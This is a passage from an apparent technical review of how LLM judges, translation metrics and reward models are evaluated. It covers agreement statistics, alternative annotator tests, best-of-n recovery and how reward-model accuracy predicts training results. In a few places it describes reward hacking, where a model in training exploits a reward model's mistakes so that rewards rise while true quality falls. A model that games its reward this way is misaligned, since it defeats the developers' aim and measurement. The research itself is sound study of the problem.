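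The easiest recommendation to follow is to define a "maybe" option before collecting any ratings. For comparisons of two responses, a "tie" option serves the same purpose.

### Separating clear items from disputed ones

Disagreement between raters also affects the usual check on a judge, which is whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a judge can pass this check because the human labels are noisy.

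Suppose two people give yes-or-no labels to 100 items and disagree on 30, so their agreement is 70%. A judge contradicts both people on 10 of the 70 items where they agree. On each of the 30 disputed items, it must agree with exactly one of them, which adds an average of 15 matches per person. Its average agreement with a person is $60 + 15 = 75\%$. The judge appears to agree with people better than they agree with each other, although it got one in seven of the undisputed items wrong.

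Elangovan and colleagues found the same effect on MNLI and SNLI, two datasets in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

| | Share of items | Agreement among people | Judge's majority with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, all items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
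| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| SNLI, all items | 100% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| All five people agree | 55% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Four of five agree | 28% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Fewer agree | 15% | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The judge seems as good as a person across all MNLI items, but it does much worse than a person on the clear ones. Its apparent advantage comes entirely from the disputed items.

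However, the split exaggerates the gap on clear items. Human agreement there is 1.00 only because the researchers selected items on which all five people agreed, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. The judge's error rate is easier to interpret. The judge contradicted all five people on 11% of the clear MNLI items and 20% of the clear SNLI items. Elangovan and colleagues had not tuned their prompts, and current models probably do better, but the same check works for any judge.

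On the most disputed MNLI items, the judge's repeated labels also agreed with each other far more than the human labels did, with an alpha of 0.93 against 0.04. A judge like this can match the majority fairly often, but running it several times won't show which items divide people. For ratings that depend on personal taste, Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing distributions, using a measure related to KL divergence. Guerdan and colleagues object that this still relies on forced choices.

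### Whether a judge can replace a rater

An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would have done. Narayanan provides that comparison for the three SummEval experts and a judge with 32 billion parameters. These are Pearson correlations:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the expert average | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
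| One expert with the average of the others | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

A correlation of about 0.6 is as good as an expert's on relevance but far below it on consistency. (The experts had seen each other's first scores before giving their final ones, which probably raised the second row.)

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a decision. Their test asks whether a judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three people who rated the same items:

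1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how well that rater's label matches the labels of the remaining raters, and how well the judge's label does. For categories, this is the share of remaining raters who gave the same label.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge matches at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater matches at least as well as the judge. If they match equally well, the item counts for both.
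4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance $\epsilon$. If it is, the judge wins against that rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Here are steps 2 and 3 for rater C on four items:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C (left out) | Judge | Better match with A and B |
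|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | Judge |
| Item 2 | yes | no | yes | no | Equal |
| Item 3 | no | no | no | no | Equal |
| Item 4 | no | no | no | yes | Rater C |

The judge and rater C each match at least as well on three of the four items, so both shares are 75%.

The allowance exists because a judge is cheaper and faster than a person, so a slightly worse one may still be worth using. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers, which makes the allowance more generous for experts, whose labels are usually the most reliable. The choice of allowance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the judge matches better on 15, the rater matches better on 20, and they are equal on 65. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on 80% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 85%.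 With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins easily ($p \approx 0.006$), but with 0.1 it doesn't ($p \approx 0.20$).

A correlation ranks judges but can't show whether the best one is good enough to replace a person. The alternative annotator test gives a yes-or-no answer to that question. Calderon and colleagues also use each judge's average share from step 3 to compare judges. Across ten datasets and six models, they found that models could sometimes replace people, and that closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

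The test has the weakness Elangovan and colleagues identified, that careless raters are easy to beat. Its result also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan's judge hardly correlated with the SummEval crowdworkers, while a single crowdworker correlated at about 0.62 with the others. The judge would almost certainly fail as a replacement for a crowdworker, but so would the experts, whose average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The usual check for noisy ratings doesn't reveal this problem, because each group was consistent even though the two were measuring different things. For coherence, the estimated reliability of the average rating, where 1 means no noise, was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers.

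Many datasets assign different people to different items, so raters can't be left out one at a time. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to such data. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks the same number of human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if the mixed labels agree with each other about as well as the all-human labels do, within a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

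### Translation metrics that rank above people

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, added human annotators to WMT's rankings of automatic metrics. They used test sets that several people had annotated, took one set of MQM scores as the reference, and treated the other human scores as if they came from another metric. No annotator contributed to more than one set of scores, because annotators' agreement with themselves would have inflated the human results.

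The table shows a selection, with ranks (some of them shared) in brackets.

| | Systems (SPA) | Passages (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| **English–German 2020** | | |
| Human, second MQM set | 0.965 (1) | 0.589 (1) |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.855 (2) | 0.517 (3) |
| **English–German 2022** | | |
| Human, second MQM set | 0.945 (1) | 0.556 (6) |
| Human, third MQM set | 0.926 (1) | 0.611 (1) |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.949 (1) | 0.576 (3) |
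| **English–German 2023** | | |
| Human, third MQM set | 0.935 (1) | 0.584 (5) |
| Human, fourth MQM set | 0.889 (2) | 0.467 (14) |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.921 (1) | 0.625 (1) |
| **English–Spanish 2024** | | |
| Human, 0-to-100 scores | 0.801 (2) | 0.638 (8) |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.861 (1) | 0.672 (4) |

Human raters were clearly ahead of translation metrics in 2020, but from 2022 the best metrics often matched or beat them. Proietti and colleagues got similar results when they used other human scores as the reference. They still consider it premature to claim that metrics evaluate translations as well as people do.

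The choice of statistic explains part of the result. People rank much lower on tie-calibrated accuracy than on SPA, and Perrella had already argued that tie calibration favors evaluators with continuous scores. Human re-annotations took the top two places for English–German under Pairwise Difference Pearson, which fits this explanation. But the choice of statistic can't explain the whole result, because CometKiwi-XXL also beat the human scores on SPA for English–Spanish.

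Noisy raters are another part. The third and fourth human sets for English–German in 2023 used the same protocol, yet their accuracies differ by almost 12 percentage points, far more than the 4 points between the third set and the best metric. (Only 145 passages had all the necessary annotations, so these figures are uncertain.)

Suppose each rater's scores correlate at $a$ with the true quality, and all errors are independent. Then two raters correlate at $a^2$ with each other. A metric that correlates at $b$ with the true quality correlates at $ab$ with a rater, so it ranks above the second rater whenever $b > a$. With $a = 0.70$ and $b = 0.75$, the metric correlates at 0.53 with a rater, and the second rater at 0.49. The metric is better than one rater, but ranking above a panel is much harder, because the average of three raters would correlate at 0.86 with the true quality.

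The model also assumes that the metric's errors are independent of the raters' errors. Metrics trained on MQM scores may learn patterns specific to the protocol or even to particular annotators, which raises their agreement without making them better at recognizing good translations. Proietti and colleagues point to a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had optimized it to match the raters.

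The best evidence against parity comes from the candidate-only sentinel, which scores a translation without seeing the original. On the English–Spanish data, it tied with the human annotators on SPA and beat them on tie-calibrated accuracy. An evaluator that can't check the meaning of a translation can't replace a person who can, so this test set was probably too easy to show the difference. The results support parity with a single annotator on some test sets, but they are too weak to show that metrics could replace human evaluation.

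*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that metrics had already overtaken crowdworkers before WMT switched to expert MQM scores. The experts then beat every metric on the 2020 data, although those metrics were also older. Proietti and colleagues suggest harder test sets and several annotations per translation. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025), Popov, Negodin and colleagues likewise conclude that progress depends on both better protocols and high-quality annotations from skilled linguists. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* describes a cheaper option, in which a second rater corrects an existing MQM annotation instead of starting again. Google's researchers found that this improved the annotations without doubling the cost.

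## Reward models and picking the best of several answers

Developers usually want an evaluator to improve other models' output, and high agreement with people doesn't guarantee that it will. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking its top-scored answer to each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have given.

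In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to one prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change. The other main use of an evaluator is training, in which a reward model scores the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many repetitions, the model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

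### Reward-model accuracy

Most benchmarks rank reward models by their accuracy on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$, of which people preferred $y^+$. If $r$ is the reward model's score and $P$ is the set of pairs, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } P \text{ with } r(y^+) > r(y^-)}{\text{number of pairs in } P}$$

Only the sign of the difference between the two scores counts, so a reward model that scores a good answer 0.9 and a poor one 0.1 gets the same credit as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49. This is harmless for best-of-n selection, because both reward models pick the same answer, but the size of the difference matters a good deal in training.

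Accuracy has a different problem in best-of-n selection, where only the top answer matters. Suppose people rank four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst. One reward model ranks them 1, 4, 3, 2, so it gets three of the six pairs right (50% accuracy) and picks the best answer. Another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, so it gets five pairs right (83%) but picks the second-best answer.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that comes closer to testing how well reward models pick the best of several answers. In five of its six subject areas, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model is right only if it gives the correct answer the highest score. Guessing is therefore right 25% of the time, instead of 50% with two answers. The sixth area has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. There, a model's result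 also depends on whether it scores the correct answers closer to each other than to the wrong ones.

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models select answers in practice. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. Part of this correlation comes from separating weak reward models from strong ones, since the models varied widely in quality, and it may be lower among the leading few. Still, accuracy measured this way is a good first filter when choosing a reward model for best-of-n selection.

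### Recovery and top-1 accuracy

Accuracy and correlation don't tell a developer how much better the selected answers will be. Landesberg measured this directly with two statistics. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best answer. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge's picks achieve:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar q_{\text{judge}} - \bar q_{\text{random}}}{\bar q_{\text{best}} - \bar q_{\text{random}}}$$

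Here $\bar q$ is the average quality of the selected answers. Recovery is 0 for a judge that picks at random, 1 for a perfect judge, and negative for a judge that does worse than random.

The two statistics can rank the same judges in opposite orders. Suppose every prompt has four answers with qualities 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, so a random pick averages 0.6. Judge J picks the best answer half the time and the worst the other half. Judge K always picks the second best.

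| | Top-1 accuracy | Average quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge J | 50% | 0.5 | −25% |
| Judge K | 0% | 0.9 | 75% |

Most users would be better off with K, but top-1 accuracy is more suitable when only the best answer is useful, for example when just one of four proofs is correct.

Landesberg's prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and the four answers to each came from Llama models of 70 and 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. These are the main results:

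| | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with equal scores | 66.5% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Top-1 accuracy (random choice: 25%) | 31.6% |

The first row is a pooled correlation, so it also includes agreement about which prompts got good answers overall. Differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. The part of the pooled correlation that comes from comparing answers to the same prompt is therefore

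$$0.27 \times \sqrt{(1-0.81)(1-0.74)} \approx 0.06$$

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts.

Ties weaken the judge further. GPT-5 could choose any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. When it gave two answers different scores, it matched the reference order 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers this to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

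Landesberg then compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In this small group, the pooled correlation ranks the judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. These data show that a pooled correlation makes a weak judge look more useful than it is, but not that it leads developers to choose the wrong judge.

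A developer can also raise the pooled correlation without changing any pick. Landesberg adjusted each judge's scores to fit the reference scores better, using a curve that never reverses the order of two scores. This raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Recovery can mislead too, because it depends on which answers are in the test. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% and its pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between good answers. Developers should therefore measure recovery on the kind of answers the judge will choose from.

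In practice, those answers usually all come from one model. Landesberg tested this case on 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores. The pooled correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%. That is too few prompts for a reliable estimate, but the gap between the two figures is in the same direction as in the main test.

The main test is also limited because it uses only one judge and one way of asking for scores. Landesberg used the dataset's reference scores as given, so they are only a proxy for true quality. A check on 512 mathematics problems avoided this by using answers that are objectively right or wrong. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was about 30%. The two correlations were closer than in the main test because most of the variance was between answers to the same problem. Recovery was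 still low, so the reference scores can't be the whole explanation for low recovery in the main test.

### Asking the judge to compare answers directly

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly might reveal differences that its separate scores don't show. Landesberg compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs of answers, with GPT-5 scoring each answer separately and also judging the pair together by choosing A, B or a tie.

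| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally. There were 3,662 such pairs on which the reference scores differed. Asked directly, GPT-5 chose one answer in nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. (The 21.1% isn't comparable with the 21.0% in the main test, because choosing between two answers is easier and 500 of the pairs included an unhelpful one.)

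It is less clear that direct comparisons help with four answers. Comparing every answer with every other takes six calls to the judge instead of four. Using whatever comparisons were available for 3,741 prompts, Landesberg found that recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six. Two smaller tests with the full set of comparisons went the other way:

| | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons |
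|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used over twice as many tokens. These tests are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is hard to reconcile with its 21.0% in the main test. A developer who picks from four or more answers should test both formats on their own data before paying for the extra calls.

Another way to break ties is to score each answer several times and average the scores. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking most of those ties didn't lead to better picks.

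### Early tests of accuracy in training

Two studies from 2024 asked whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how good a model trained on its scores will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by reversing a different share of the preference labels in each one's training data. They treated each in turn as the true human preference and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they used the substitute both for best-of-n selection and for training Llama 3 8B with PPO, a standard algorithm for learning from scores. They measured success by a ratio much like recovery:

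$$\frac{\text{true score using the substitute} - \text{true score at the start}}{\text{true score using the true reward} - \text{true score at the start}}$$

The substitute's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with success in best-of-n selection and 0.61 with success in PPO training. Reward models of similar accuracy often gave quite different results. Wen and colleagues think best-of-n is more predictable because it changes the output less. It only picks among answers the model already writes, while PPO can push the model toward answers that were rare or absent before.

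Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used real people's preferences instead of simulated ones. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B with each of nine leading reward models. Chatbot Arena users then compared the copies in 12,190 blind votes. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original, and several of the reward models brought no improvement.

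A reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these ratings best, while Spearman and Kendall correlations barely predicted them. The correlation between accuracy and the ratings rose to as much as 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, such as coding or hard prompts. They attribute this to a model in training being able to exploit any area where the reward model is weak. All these figures are uncertain, because a correlation of 0.80 from nine reward models has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, and because Frick and colleagues tried many statistics and categories.

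Most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about accuracy comes from what they compared. Both found that accuracy was positively related to training results. The system-level correlations that failed in Frick and colleagues' test measured whether a reward model ranked 20 chatbots in the same order as people did. Wen and colleagues computed correlations across five answers to the same prompt, and these predicted training results about as well as accuracy did (0.69 for Kendall and 0.67 for accuracy).

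The training methods also differed. Frick and colleagues used DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, whereas PPO uses the scores themselves. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one the reward model scored highest out of 16, and the rejected answer was one it ranked lower. Only the order of the scores affected DPO training, so it makes sense that a statistic based on order did well.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

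Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explained how the size of the gaps affects training. In the simplest mathematical version, an algorithm like PPO pushes the model toward an answer $y$ with a strength of

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model currently gives that answer and $\bar r$ is the average score of its answers. Take a model that gives a good and a poor answer equally often:

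| | Scores | Push toward the good answer | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.200 | 0.16 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.0001 |

Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but the second gives a training signal 40 times weaker. The last column shows the variance of the scores over the answers that the model is likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum training time ten times as long.

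Multiplying all the scores by 40 would fix this example, but it wouldn't fix a reward model whose large gaps are between answers the language model almost never gives. Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the language model, so the best reward model for one language model can be a bad choice for another. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and each of two reward models scores only one of them highly. A language model that sometimes gives the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first and hardly at all from the other.

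Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model's scores as a stand-in for true human preference. They trained five reward models and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. It improved the language model much more slowly than reward models that ordered only about 60% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. In the first few passes through the data, training on one of the inaccurate reward models worked better than training on the true scores.

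After one pass, the improvement in true score had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had built one to be accurate and slow. With longer training, the inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true score could start to fall as the language model exploited their mistakes.

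High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance every time and produced the largest increase in its own scores. But it was inaccurate, and the true scores didn't rise to match.

None of this applies to best-of-n selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small its gaps.

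### Benchmark scores and training results since 2025

Malik and colleagues found the same contrast between the two uses. Besides the best-of-n test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO using 17 different reward models. The reward models that scored lowest on their benchmark gave worse results, but above a score of about 50, a higher score no longer led to a better trained model.

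Some reward models with top benchmark scores did badly when used to train another model. Most of them were built from a different base model than the one being trained, and others had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore suggest that developers follow the highest-scoring reward model's training recipe, starting from the same family as the model they want to train, rather than simply download that reward model.

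Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some of a reward model's mistakes can speed up training. The paper is a follow-up to Razin's study by some of the same researchers. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer (true score 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 20% of the time and a bad one (−1) otherwise.

| | Push toward the excellent answer | Push toward the mediocre answer |
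|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.016 | 0.284 |
| Mediocre answer wrongly scored −1 | 0.020 | −0.004 |

With the true scores, the model first learns to give the mediocre answer, because it already gives that answer more often. Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay stuck on that answer arbitrarily long. With the wrong score, it moves toward the excellent answer from the start. The wrong score would count as a mistake in measuring accuracy if a test pair matched the mediocre answer with a bad one.

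They used this theory to design a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the worse answer scores below the average for the model in training, because training won't push the model toward that answer. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Although these experiments again used a reward model in place of human preference, they suggest that no small correction to accuracy will make it a reliable guide to training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also describes the relationship between accuracy and training results as poorly understood.

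*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons that generative reward models give for their verdicts. It compares two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that have nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B model improved steadily when trained with Qwen3-14B, but when it was trained with RRM-32B, its rewards kept rising while its results on independent tests collapsed.

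The difference showed up in the explanations. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each preference and check whether the reward model's explanation gave the same main reason. For instance, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic answer, but only because the answer used bullet points. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues defined a fidelity score as the share of pairs with both the right verdict and the right reason, and tested whether it or accuracy better predicted training results.

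Their correlations cover only seven reward models, and the collapse makes RRM-32B an extreme outlier. The last two columns leave it out, using the published results for the other six:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
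| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is the better predictor either way, but most of its advantage comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. There is no good reason to ignore RRM-32B, because it caused a collapse and developers want to foresee collapses. But it is only one case, and more reward models that cause collapses would be needed to show that fidelity reliably identifies them.

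The choice of agreement statistic also matters when researchers measure whether a benchmark predicts later results. *Personalized RewardBench* uses several statistics to compare its ranking of reward models with their rankings in best-of-n selection and in PPO training. NDCG, which gives the most weight to the top of a list, is 0.92 for best-of-n and 0.93 for PPO, but Spearman's correlation is only 0.26 and 0.37, respectively. The high NDCG values are hard to interpret because a rival benchmark had an NDCG of 0.66 for best-of-n even though its ranking was essentially unrelated to the results (weighted Kendall's $\tau$ of −0.07).
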